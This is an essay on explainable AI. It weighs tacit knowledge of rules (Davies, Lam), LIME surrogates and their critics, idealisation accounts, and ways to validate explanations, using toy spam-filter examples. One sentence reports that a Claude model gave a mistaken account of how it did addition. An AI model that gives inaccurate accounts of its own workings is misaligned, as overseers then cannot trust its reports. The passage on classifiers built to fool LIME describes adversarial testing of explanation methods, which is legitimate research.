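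Davies therefore added a test of revision. Suppose the speaker discovers that *a* stands for Jack and not John. With one axiom per word, correcting the axiom for *a* changes what all ten sentences mean, whereas with the grid the speaker has to correct ten cells.

This test can distinguish even theories that are almost the same. In the 20-axiom theory, each predicate's axiom includes instructions for combining it with a name. Stating those instructions once, as a separate principle, gives a theory with 21 axioms. A speaker who changed that principle would reinterpret all 100 sentences in one step, while a speaker with the 20-axiom theory would have to revise ten axioms. The five per cent in the title of Davies's 1987 paper, *Tacit knowledge and semantic theory: can a five per cent difference matter?*, is presumably the step from 20 axioms to 21.

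The blog post considers whether another version of the nutrient story could defeat the revision test as well. We might add a mechanism to the grid that copies every correction to the other cells in the same row. But this mechanism would have to track which sentences share a word and update their meanings together. It would then be doing the job of an axiom, so it is not clear that the speaker would still be a counterexample.

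### Between a written rule and mere conformity

Davies also asked whether neural networks could have tacit knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains Davies's answer by placing tacit knowledge between a stronger and a weaker way of having a rule.

The stronger one is explicit representation. Cyc, a hand-built system from the 1980s, stores facts and rules and looks them up as needed. A programmer with access to the store can read them directly.

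Conformity, the weaker one, requires only that the system's outputs match the rule. Budding imagines a network that tells cats from dogs. It may conform both to the rule that pointed ears mean "cat" and floppy ears mean "dog" and to the rule that slitted pupils mean "cat" and round pupils mean "dog". Testing it on a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils could show which rule describes its outputs better, but not what happens inside the network, since two networks can give the same output for every picture and still work quite differently.

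A system tacitly knows a rule only if the causes of its behaviour mirror the rule. Conforming to the rule is not enough, but the rule need not be written down anywhere. Davies tests for this by taking a group of inputs and outputs that share a pattern and asking whether there is "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" behind them all. Budding illustrates this with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network meets this condition for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if one internal mechanism leads from all the different prompts mentioning the tower to "Paris", but not if it has memorised each prompt separately, even if it gets every one right.

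Davies set two further conditions. The inputs and outputs must mean something, and inputs with related meanings must share an internal property that causes the same mechanism to process them. He thought the second condition ruled out networks that spread each piece of information over many units, because their internal pattern for "coffee" is different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar patterns are enough to meet this condition, and that modern language models have them. Experiments are needed to determine whether such models have common causes for related outputs.

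Evans and Davies's approach also answers Quine. Researchers can find out which of two equivalent rules a system uses by intervening on the suspected common factor and seeing which outputs change. If it is a common factor, the answers to all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower should change together, while those about the Brandenburg Gate stay the same. In a network that has memorised each prompt with its answer, changing one stored pair affects only that pair. Such tests are much easier to run on networks than on people, since researchers with a copy of a model can alter any number in it, run it again and undo the change.

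### Lam's argument

Lam (2022), in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, used this idea to assess explanations of AI systems. The argument can be reconstructed as follows, with the second step borrowed from Quine:

1. Every explanation of a system's behaviour expresses a rule. LIME's explanation of the YouTube comment, for example, amounts to the rule that "channel!" makes a comment more likely to be spam.
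2. Many rules can fit the same outputs, so a good fit does not show which of them the system uses.
3. If researchers can localise a rule in the system's internals, we can take the system to have tacit knowledge of it.
4. LIME offers only a statistical argument for its explanations, because it never looks at the internals.
5. Some methods do study the internals and look for components that people can interpret. Of these, only methods along the lines of Chris Olah's establish tacit knowledge well enough.

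In 2017 Olah, a researcher known for studying individual parts of image-recognition networks, published a guide to feature visualisation with two colleagues. This technique generates an image that makes a chosen part of a network respond as strongly as possible. If the image is full of dogs' heads, that part may detect dogs' heads.

Lam concludes that internal explanations are more valuable than statistical ones, which is milder than calling LIME's explanations worthless. Still, this conclusion changes what would count as validating them. Running LIME on ten times as many copies of the YouTube comment would give a better estimate of what happens when "channel!" is missing, but it would not help us learn whether some part of the classifier responds to "channel!" across comments.

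Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give an example of how such knowledge is useful. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. An explanation that highlighted the label would be correct, but it wouldn't show why CLIP classified the image by the label rather than the fruit. Inside the model, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explained the mistake and let them predict how CLIP would respond to other labels.

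Kästner and Crook add that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed the problem. That depends on which tests count as ordinary, since anyone who thought to try a few labelled objects could have found it from the outputs alone. Knowing about the neurons gives people a reason to try this. A local explanation of one unlabelled photograph of an apple would not have suggested the experiment.

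### Two machines with the same outputs

The two-word spam filter shows how Davies's test works in practice. Call the version that looks up its four answers in a table machine A, and the version that computes them machine B. B's rule is

f = 0.2 + 0.1 × first + 0.6 × (first and second together)

LIME returns the same coefficients, 0.5 and 0.4, for both machines, so we have to change something inside them to tell them apart. In B, we raise the 0.1 to 0.2. In A, we raise only the stored answer for messages with just the first word, from 0.3 to 0.4.

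| Message | Both machines, before | B, after the change | A, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Only the first | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only the second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Changing one number in B shifted the outputs for both messages that contain the first word, but not for the other two. The 0.1 is therefore a causal common factor, and in Davies's sense B tacitly knows the rule that the first word adds 0.1. Producing the same effect in A requires changing two entries.

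Storing both of A's first-word answers on the same memory chip would not give A a common factor, because an engineer who wanted to correct how A treats the first word would still have to rewrite two answers. A might seem to have a common factor because removing the chip would erase both answers at once, but the chip's role is like that of Davies's nutrients.

B's other term is a harder case because only one of the four messages contains both words. Raising the 0.6 changes a single output, just as editing one of A's entries does, so the test cannot distinguish a rule about the combination from a stored exception. Looking for a common cause makes sense only when a rule covers several cases. In a filter for longer messages, the same pair of words would appear in many texts, and changing the 0.6 would shift the outputs for all of them.

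Neither machine contains LIME's 0.5 or 0.4. LIME's formula is also slightly wrong about all four messages, so the machines don't even conform to it, which is a much easier test than tacitly knowing it. Quine's puzzle arises only for rules that fit perfectly, so it doesn't arise for an approximate surrogate like this one.

The looser claim that each word counts towards spam is more accurate. For the first word, it is true of both B's internals and its outputs, because B includes the 0.1 term whenever that word appears, but B has no such term for the second word.

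LIME can also be exactly right. Suppose that a machine C computes

f = 0.05 + 0.5 × first + 0.4 × second

A least-squares fit recovers exactly the 0.5 and 0.4 that C uses. But LIME would return the same explanation for a table that stored C's four answers, and that explanation would be unfaithful to the table. The strongest point in Lam's favour seems to be that LIME provides no evidence that its explanation matches the system's own rule, even when it does.

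Lam contrasts statistical methods with internal ones, but internal methods can also give statistical results. We identified B's rule by changing a number and observing the outputs, and in a large network such an experiment would give averages with a margin of error. We could even use LIME to read the results, and after the changes above it returns 0.6 and 0.4 for B, and about 0.53 and 0.33 for A. The important difference is that an intervention alters the machine, whereas LIME on its own alters only the message.

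### When the outputs are all that matters

Defenders of LIME can reply that they never claimed to describe a model's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues designed the method to work without access to them. If LIME's explanations are statistics of a function, in Bordt and colleagues' sense, they are the same whether a rule or a lookup table computes the function.

Many practical questions are only about outputs. A bank that wants to know whether changing an applicant's sex would change the decision needs the same answer whether the machine is like A or like B. Kästner and Crook accept that LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and may be all they need for that purpose. They add that counterfactual explanations can tell people what to change to get a different decision.

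Zhang and colleagues could not inspect the internals of COMPAS, and neither can the defendants whose risk it scores. If a valid explanation had to state a rule that somebody had found in the internals, nobody outside the company that owns such a system could have a valid explanation of it.

Defenders who make this reply can say that deleting "channel!" lowers the probability of spam, which is a causal claim only about inputs and outputs, but they cannot say that the classifier has a rule about "channel!" or that it adds a certain amount whenever the word appears. Nor can they assume that the word will matter in a very different comment. Kästner and Crook mainly object that LIME neither shows how a model's internal structure turns inputs into outputs nor lets people predict what the model will do in new situations.

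Lam's standard therefore seems right for claims about how a model works, but too strict as a condition on every explanation. This is compatible with Lam's own conclusion that internal explanations have "unique strengths".

### Whether such states are knowledge

Lam's argument also depends on a system being able to know a rule, and many philosophers doubt that "know" is the right word, even for people. Evans himself denied that tacit knowledge was a kind of belief. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, warn friends about it, serve it to an enemy or eat a tiny amount every day to build up resistance. The belief combines with the person's other beliefs and can serve any number of aims. A rat that has been ill after eating the food has only learned to avoid it. Evans thought that tacit knowledge of grammar was similarly limited, because people use it only for speaking and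 understanding.

A spam filter's rule about the first word is even more limited, because it affects only one number and the filter has no other tasks that could use the rule.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed a test that would keep tacit knowledge closer to the ordinary kind. He compared such knowledge to unconscious feelings in psychoanalysis, which patients may eventually recognise as their own. Nagel thought that if speakers who hear a rule of grammar stated clearly can recognise it "from the inside" as the one they have been following, we have good reason to say they knew it all along. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Stich doubted that this would happen often, because most of the rules linguists propose are too abstract and technical.

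Some AI systems can answer the question, but their answers are not much use as evidence. The Claude model, for example, gave a mistaken account of how it did addition.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit knowledge in Evans's sense "isn't any form of knowledge". Speakers need not grasp any of the concepts in the theory they supposedly know, and the theory plays no part in their reasons for saying anything. On this view, Evans and Davies have only found better evidence about which theory matches the causes of people's behaviour.

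The post also reports an objection by Crispin Wright that matters more for AI. Wright pointed out that a theory could mirror the causes of someone's speech even if those causes respond only to the form of the words and have nothing to do with meaning. Similarly, researchers might find a unit in a spam filter that is active for every comment containing "channel!" and call it a detector of self-promotion. Intervening on the unit could show that it affects the outputs for all those comments, but to justify the label, they would also have to check how it responds to self-promotion in other words and to innocent comments about the English Channel.

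Budding uses the term "tacit knowledge" because others do and leaves open whether it is knowledge in any stronger sense. This is reasonable because Lam's standard does not depend on the word. Replacing "the system tacitly knows the rule" with "the outputs that fall under the rule have a common internal cause" would not change the experiments.

Wording may still affect people who read the explanations. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, an article in *Minds and Machines*, argues that we can explain a decision by the decision-maker's reasons only if the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Opaque models do not meet this condition, so the article recommends treating explanations of them as causal. It warns that talk of reasons could create false expectations and lead people to rely on the systems too much. Telling a loan applicant that the bank's model "knows"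 a rule about short credit histories could have the same effect.

### Rules without a single location

Lam requires researchers to localise a rule. Localisation is a standard method in biology, where researchers explain an organism by dividing what it does into simpler functions and finding the part responsible for each. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) recommends the same approach for neural networks. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) goes further and measures a system's mechanistic interpretability by how far it allows researchers to match functions with parts.

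But Davies's condition is that the outputs have a common cause, and a cause can have several parts. Suppose machine B stored its 0.1 as two numbers of 0.05 in different places. Raising either one would still shift both first-word outputs together, although neither is the whole rule. Or suppose B had a spare copy of the 0.1 that took over whenever someone changed the original. Changing the original would then have no effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that B had no such rule.

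Budding notes that several layers of a network often do similar work, so a common factor may span more than one layer and researchers may find only part of it. A single unit can also contribute to several unrelated functions, in which case an intervention aimed at one rule also changes outputs unrelated to that rule.

One solution is to broaden what counts as a part, as Kästner and Crook do by including circuits of many neurons and patterns spread across a network. This makes the requirement much easier to meet, perhaps too easy. With millions of units to combine, researchers could probably find a pattern that correlates with almost any rule they had in mind. They would need to intervene on the pattern to show that it has any effect.

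*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* suggests instead designing networks so that their functions have definite locations. That could help with future systems, as long as they perform as well as other networks, but it does not help explain models already in use.

The same distinction between being active and having an effect raises a problem for the methods Lam prefers. Feature visualisation shows what makes a part of a network respond, but a common factor must also lead to the outputs. A part might respond strongly to dogs' heads without affecting the rest of the network. Kästner and Crook report Freiesleben's conclusion that neither feature visualisation nor network dissection, a technique that matches units to concepts people recognise, is enough to infer what a part of a network does. If he is right, the kind of method Lam singles out does not establish tacit knowledge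 without interventions. Kästner and Crook think that no single technique will be enough, and recommend combining several in a coordinated investigation, as biologists do.

### Networks and look-up tables

Schröder (1998) raised a more basic objection in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, arguing that Davies's criterion wrongly groups distributed networks with look-up tables. This is presumably because Davies claimed that such networks have no internal property shared by all inputs about, say, coffee. Without a shared property, the networks have no common causes for related outputs, which is also true of look-up tables.

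The result is odd because a table has no answer for an input that isn't in it, while a network that has learned from examples can often handle new ones. A test that puts both in the same class misses something that an explanation of the network ought to include.

Schröder responded by modifying the criterion, arguing that a single structure can give a thing several dispositions. The structure of glass, for example, makes it both brittle and transparent, and we would not expect to find a separate part responsible for each. The weights of a network might similarly produce behaviour that follows many rules, with no separate cause for any of them. Schröder also suggested that a rule could be psychologically real without having effects of its own. If that is possible, failing to localise a rule does not prove that the system lacks it. Budding proposed a smaller change, that related inputs need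 only have similar internal patterns. This keeps the requirement of a common cause but makes it easier for a network to meet.

Others accepted that networks have no internal rules, but thought that rules could still describe them. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) discusses a "Newtonian" account by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. On this account, a grammar correctly describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, much as Newton's laws describe the motion of everyday objects although the underlying physics is different. Knowledge of the grammar, explicit or tacit, does not cause the network's behaviour. The article contrasts this with an account it calls "rogue", on which one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, embodies the rules.

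If Smolensky's account is true of a network, researchers who search its internals will not find the grammar, and by Lam's standard the grammar does not explain what the network does. However, physicists still use Newton's laws to explain the paths of cannonballs.

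## The view that explanations are idealised models judged by the understanding they give

Some philosophers of science defend LIME while accepting that a surrogate misdescribes the model. They judge the surrogate by how much it helps people understand the model, much as Newton's laws can help an engineer understand why a bridge collapsed even though they are not strictly true. These philosophers have to answer the best-known objection to surrogates, which comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin.

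### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, people could use it instead. Since they keep the original, the two must differ somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one in ten cases, and a defendant or patient has no way of knowing whether theirs is one of them.

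This argument works better against global surrogates than against LIME. A local formula could match the model exactly for applicants similar to one person but be useless for everybody else, so it couldn't replace the model. In practice this is a weak defence of LIME, because its formulas often fit the model poorly even near the input.

Rudin's more serious complaint is that a surrogate can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores for the risk of reoffending, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS does not seem to be linear. A linear imitation could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it. The same doubt applies to the random forest that Zhang and colleagues trained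 to imitate COMPAS.

LIME is less exposed to this problem when it can query the model. ProPublica had only the scores of real people, whose age, criminal record and race are correlated. LIME can change one input and hold the others fixed, so a feature that the model ignores should get a coefficient close to zero.

Rudin also objects that many explanations leave out too much. In one example, a heat map of the evidence that a photograph showed a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the map for a flute. Each map showed which parts of the picture the network used but not how it used them.

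Rudin recommends calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which is close to Bordt and colleagues' view that they are statistics. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants models that people can read directly. A list of three rules using only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data.

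These are strong reasons to try a readable model first, at least for data with meaningful columns. They are weaker for images and language, where large networks have a clear advantage and nobody has a three-rule model that can replace them.

### Fleisher's reply

The philosopher Will Fleisher answered Rudin and other critics in 2022. He called their complaint the rationalisation objection, because it treats a surrogate as a plausible story made up after the event. He set it out as an argument:

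1. A surrogate computes a different function from the model.
2. It reproduces the model's outputs imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably gives people little understanding of the model.
4. Surrogates therefore probably give people little understanding of the models they explain.

Fleisher grants that surrogates are imperfect and differ from the models they explain. He argues that they can still give understanding, because successful scientific models have the same two defects.

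On his account, a loan applicant understands a refusal if she grasps some information about what caused it and can use it, for example to work out what would have changed the decision. Feeling that she understands is not enough, so Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights would fail this test no matter how convincing its users found it.

Scientists call a deliberate falsehood in a model an idealisation. Physics textbooks describe blocks sliding down planes without friction. The ideal gas law,

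PV = nRT

relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. Its derivation treats molecules as if they took up no space and never attracted one another. Real molecules do both, but at low pressure and high temperature this makes almost no difference to the result.

Fleisher lists three ways such falsehoods help. They make a model simple enough to follow. They can also signal that something is unimportant. For example, a physicist who sets the forces between molecules to zero tells other physicists that they can ignore those forces here. Finally, they can leave out real causes to isolate one of interest. Vampire bats feed neighbours that have failed to find blood, and biologists explain this with a model of repeated favours between pairs of bats. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction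 do affect how bats evolve, but leaving them out makes it easier to see why returning favours benefits a bat.

According to Fleisher, LIME's surrogates have all three features. A short linear formula is easy to follow. An image with most of its patches greyed out shows that those patches hardly affected the prediction. LIME also concentrates on small changes to the input, which isolates the causes people can act on. For example, a loan applicant would rather hear about a modest rise in income than about a large change to her past borrowing.

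Fleisher admits that mistakes can make a model simpler too. Simplicity counts in a surrogate's favour only if the surrogate also fits the evidence and makes useful predictions, as a good scientific model does. He also admits that current methods often contradict one another and that successful uses of them may be rare. He concludes only that being false does not disqualify a surrogate.

That much seems right, but it doesn't justify any particular explanation, as the two-word spam filter shows. LIME gave the two words separate coefficients of 0.5 and 0.4. The gas law leaves out forces that hardly matter, whereas this surrogate leaves out the largest term in the filter's rule, the 0.6 for the two words together. It might still pass as an idealisation of the bat kind for someone who wanted only the average effect of each word, but it would mislead a user who wanted to know why this message scored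 0.9.

Physicists also know where the gas law becomes inaccurate, and can switch to the more complicated van der Waals equation at high pressure. LIME's users can tell from the R-squared that the formula misses something, but not what or where.

### Understanding instead of explanation

Philosophers have traditionally required an explanation to be true. If a homeowner thinks vandals burned down her house when the cause was faulty wiring, she does not understand why it burned down. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that nobody can meet this requirement for an opaque network, and that researchers should aim for understanding instead. An engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge with Newtonian physics relies on a false theory, but it would be odd to deny that she can understand the collapse. Her theory is wrong about effects far too small to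 bring down a bridge, unlike the homeowner's belief, which is wrong about what caused the fire.

Páez compares a good surrogate to an underground railway map. The map distorts distances and the routes of the tunnels, but it has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges. A surrogate likewise has to fit the model closely enough for its purpose, come with enough information about its limits, and be comprehensible to the people who will use it. These demands conflict, and the best balance for a software engineer may be useless to a parole officer. Among the studies in a large survey of methods, Páez found none that measured how long real users took to understand a surrogate.

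A person who understands something can also say what would happen if things were different. Many people know that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but few could say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to the temperature. Predicting that takes some knowledge of how the atmosphere works as a whole. Páez concludes that understanding a single decision requires some understanding of the model that made it.

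For this reason, Páez is more critical of LIME than the railway map suggests. LIME lets people alter an input and watch the output, which in Páez's view supports only weak generalisations. Relying on it means trusting the model like an oracle, with little protection if new data differ from the old. Páez prefers surrogates that cover more of the model's behaviour, such as decision trees. But researchers usually fit those trees to inputs and outputs as well, and a tree fitted this way covers more cases than LIME but gives no more access to the model's internals.

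In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez disputes Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's view that complexity is no obstacle to explanation. On their account, a complete list of a network's weights, together with the input, explains the output because the output follows from them. Páez replies that such a list does not connect the weights with anything recognisable in the input, which is a good reason to doubt that it would help anyone. Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings would predict equally well. This is mistaken about the finished network, since anyone with a copy of the model can read its weights, even if the training data do not determine them.

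The chapter proposes judging understanding by how successfully people use the system. Researchers can therefore test understanding by giving people tasks and seeing how well they do.

### Different questions for different people

If understanding depends on the user, different users may need different explanations. Zednik (2019) developed this idea in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, using a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr devised for explaining vision. Zednik distinguishes four questions about a system and uses a bank's loan software as the main example.

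| Question | What it asks about the loan software | Who mostly asks it | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | Which outputs go with which inputs | Staff who enter the data | Heat maps, LIME |
| Why? | Which facts about applicants the outputs track | Loan officers, applicants, regulators | Heat maps, LIME |
| How? | Which internal steps lead from input to output | Engineers | Feature detectors, diagnostic classifiers |
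| Where? | Which hardware carries out those steps | Engineers, occasionally regulators | Feature detectors in some cases |

Feature detectors are units that respond to one recognisable thing, such as trees in a picture, and affect the output. Diagnostic classifiers are separate networks that researchers train to read information from the activity of the network being studied.

Zednik uses "why" in a special sense, which he illustrates with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. In the training pictures, the friendly tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Describing which pictures got which label would answer the "what" question. Answering the "why" question means discovering that the labels depend on the weather, and an explanation that highlighted the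 sky would be enough to show this without examining the network's internals.

On this scheme, LIME and the study of internals do not compete. To ask for a rule that the system tacitly knows is to ask a "how" question. An engineer may need the answer to repair the software, but an applicant may not need it. Assigning LIME to a question does not show that it answers it correctly, and Zednik warns that linear approximations cover a limited range of inputs and may oversimplify.

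### Telling an idealisation from a deception

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM was using a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, assumed nitrogen from roads travels only five kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses this case to show that Fleisher's argument leaves open what distinguishes a good idealisation from a misleading one, since the gas law and the nitrogen model both contain deliberate falsehoods.

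Sullivan's framework for "separating idealisations from deceptive explanations" checks an explanation in stages. Researchers first state the explanation's purpose. Next, they identify the kind of idealisation it uses and justify that choice. They then turn the aims of that kind of idealisation into a rule that an explanation can pass or fail. Finally, they check that the version shown to users serves the stated purpose and makes its limits clear. An explanation can fail at any stage, or because two stages do not match.

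As a working assumption, Sullivan treats LIME as a minimalist idealisation. This is the kind that the gas law represents, and it may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan considers three rules for testing this:

- **Map:** the surrogate gives the same output as the model for every input.
- **Elimination:** removing any combination of the features that the explanation calls irrelevant leaves the model's decision unchanged.
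- **Probability:** the chosen rule holds with a probability above some threshold, instead of always.

The spam filter shows how the rules differ. Suppose a score above 0.5 counts as spam. LIME's two-word formula then gives the same decision as the filter for all four possible messages, so it passes the map rule for decisions even though it misses the effect of combining the words. This illustrates Sullivan's worry that a surrogate can match every decision without revealing the reasons for it. The shorter formula, 0.2 + 0.5 × first, treats the second word as irrelevant. Deleting that word from the full message lowers the filter's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and reverses the decision, so the shorter formula fails the elimination rule. The two-word formula treats neither word as irrelevant, so the elimination rule has nothing to test. Neither rule detects a formula that uses the right words but combines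 them wrongly.

Checking elimination in full also takes a lot of computation. If an explanation keeps ten words of a fifty-word text, the other forty can be deleted in about a trillion combinations. Researchers would have to test a sample of these and settle for the probability version.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably fail as minimalist idealisations. SHAP is a related method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the model about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP did not reveal the most important feature. Sullivan also finds a problem at the first stage, because Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to create trust. Patients often trust a diagnosis without understanding it, so an explanation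 can create trust without giving understanding.

This verdict rests on a qualitative review of other people's experiments. The 85% figure concerns the map rule, a harsh standard for a method meant to work only near one input. Classifiers designed to produce misleading LIME explanations show that a dishonest company could abuse LIME, but not how often it misleads people about ordinary models. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly. Koriche and colleagues' relevance error comes close to doing so, and LIME's weaker results on it are more direct evidence for Sullivan's suspicion.

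Counterfactual explanations fail for a different reason. Someone has to choose which of many possible changes to report, and the right choice depends on the purpose. An explanation can therefore mislead even if, as supporters say, it cannot be false because it reports what the model really does with a changed input. Suppose an applicant's sex had the greatest effect on a bank's decision to refuse her a loan. A counterfactual meant to help her get a loan would omit her sex, which she can't act on, and might give paying off a debt as the change to make. That could be good advice but a very misleading account of why the bank refused her.

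Advice must also be right about the world. A model and an explanation of it may both treat income and working hours as unrelated, but a person who cuts her hours will usually earn less. Good advice therefore requires some knowledge of how the features affect one another in real life. Sullivan cites a survey that found most work on such advice does not aim for this.

Sullivan's main remedy is to use several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond for different purposes. For example, tricks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although tricks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But combining explanations that disagree would require a rule, and seeing several charts may confuse people. Sullivan thinks this approach may be useful only to engineers and auditors.

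### Testing an explanation against its rivals

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that researchers should treat explanations from methods like LIME as scientific hypotheses and test them. Otherwise, they say, the explanations remain "just so stories", the biologists' name for evolutionary tales that nobody could prove wrong. They use the history of scurvy to show that "citrus juice cures scurvy" fitted a good deal of evidence but was the wrong explanation. British sailors began to receive regular lemon juice against scurvy in the 1790s, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed for no apparent reason. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper had made it much less effective, and West Indian limes were a poor substitute for Mediterranean lemons. Chemists explained these failures when they identified vitamin C.

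A useful test has to separate an explanation from its rivals. Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

power = (P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)) / (P(H given E) + P(H given not-E))

The power of H to explain E runs from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E, through 0, when H has no bearing on E, to 1, when H explains E perfectly. With the best evidence, this power is close to 1 for one hypothesis and close to −1 for its rival.

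One hypothesis about the spam filter is that each word raises the score by itself. Another is that the second word matters only alongside the first. We can test them by comparing a message containing only the second word with an empty one. The score should rise by about 0.4 if the words work separately, and stay the same if the second word needs the first. If the hypotheses start out equally likely and there is a 5% chance of error either way, finding no rise would have a power of 0.9 for the combination hypothesis and −0.9 for its rival. The filter gives both messages 0.2, so the score does not rise.

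Running LIME again on the same message would have no power to distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict much the same coefficients as before.

Boge and Mosig are mainly interested in explanations of the world. For example, if a network recognises tumours and LIME highlights a certain kind of tissue, a doctor might infer something about the disease. They recommend an approach from medical imaging: researchers combine the highlighted regions with medical knowledge to form a hypothesis, then test it with a new experiment. Testing the network on more images from the original experiment is not enough, because those images may share the same peculiarity. The hypothesis about the tumour can also be wrong when the explanation of the network is correct, because the network may have learned to recognise something other than the tumour.

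Others draw similar lessons from the philosophy of science. Schirris (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, says a good explanation should be open to criticism and hard to vary. The story that the sun rises because the sun gods wake up is easy to vary, since any other gods would do. Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, propose building a scientific theory of an opaque model. They follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who thought a theory need only be right about what people can observe.

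### Causes, reasons and hidden assumptions

People who ask why a bank refused them often want the bank's reasons, not just a cause, so that they can dispute those reasons. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that an official who acts on a system's recommendation can be responsible for the decision only if an explanation of the recommendation is available, and that reasons are an especially suitable form of explanation for this purpose.

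*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* replies that LIME and similar methods cannot supply reason explanations on either of the two main philosophical accounts of reasons. On one account, reasons are mental states that cause an action and include a view about what counts in favour of it. It is unclear how a network's internal states could amount to such a view. On the other account, giving someone's reasons means showing how the decision looked right from their perspective. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of her short credit history can say why a short history should count against her, but a coefficient of −0.3 does not explain why it should.

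*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the comparison between opaque models and people, who are also opaque but whose simplified reasons we accept without a full causal account. Surrogates can still be idealised models, because the gas law is one too and it does not give reasons either. But the objection does limit what an official can do with a LIME chart. The chart may help to show that credit history affected the score, but the bank still has to justify using a model that works that way.

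In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) examined the papers that introduced different explanation methods and found that the methods also rest on different ideas of what an explanation is. They class LIME as "contemporary realist", meaning that it assumes there are facts about why the model gave its output, but that people can study them only from a limited standpoint. They class layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back to individual pixels, as "interpretive", because its inventors defended it largely by showing that its pictures looked sensible. Mattioli and colleagues warn that testing a method by the standards of another class of methods may be meaningless.

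The warning is useful for heat maps designed to match human expectations, because looking right is then poor evidence about the network. But the groups reflect how researchers justified their methods more than what the results mean. Integrated gradients falls into a third group, "postmodern", because it explains an input only in comparison with a reference image. Yet its results for images resemble LIME's when the model is smooth. Two methods that give similar numbers for the same network can hardly need incompatible tests, whatever their inventors believed about explanation.

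### What would validate a LIME explanation

On this view, validation starts with a purpose. Suppose a moderator wants to know why a classifier marked "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" as spam, and LIME's explanation keeps only "channel!". The explanation is a good idealisation if the six words and symbols it leaves out don't affect the classification of this comment. The moderator can check by deleting them in all 63 combinations and seeing whether the classifier still marks the comment as spam. For a longer comment, the moderator would have to test a random sample of deletions.

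The moderator should then look for a rival explanation and a test that distinguishes the two. Perhaps "channel!" matters only when the comment invites people to visit. Testing the classifier on new comments that contain the word but no invitation would help decide between the two explanations and show how far the first applies beyond the original comment. Finally, an experiment with people is needed to find out whether moderators who see the explanation can predict the classifier's decisions better than those who don't.

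These checks require more than a high R-squared, but none requires finding a rule inside the classifier. Some philosophers would consider that too lenient. Schuster and Boge (2025) hold that a trustworthy explanation must reflect the processes behind a prediction, and a classifier that had memorised its answers could pass every check the moderator makes.

LIME's standard output includes none of these checks, so a LIME chart by itself is an untested hypothesis about the model. Even for the same classifier, some charts will pass the checks and others will fail, because a word that doesn't affect how one comment is classified may be decisive for another.

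## The view that justified trust rests on tested reliability

Some philosophers think a person can be justified in believing an opaque model's output if the process behind it is reliable, even if nobody can explain the output. In the same way, doctors who prescribed aspirin before anyone understood how it worked had good reason to trust it, because it had relieved people's pain for many years. LIME's explanations are also the output of a computer program, so trusting them on these grounds would require a record showing that LIME itself is reliable.

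### When trust is warranted

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) define trusting a model as believing that it can do a particular job and accepting the risk that it will fail. A loan officer who trusts a credit model, for example, accepts the risk that an applicant with a good score will default. The trust is warranted if it results from the model's actual ability to do the job.

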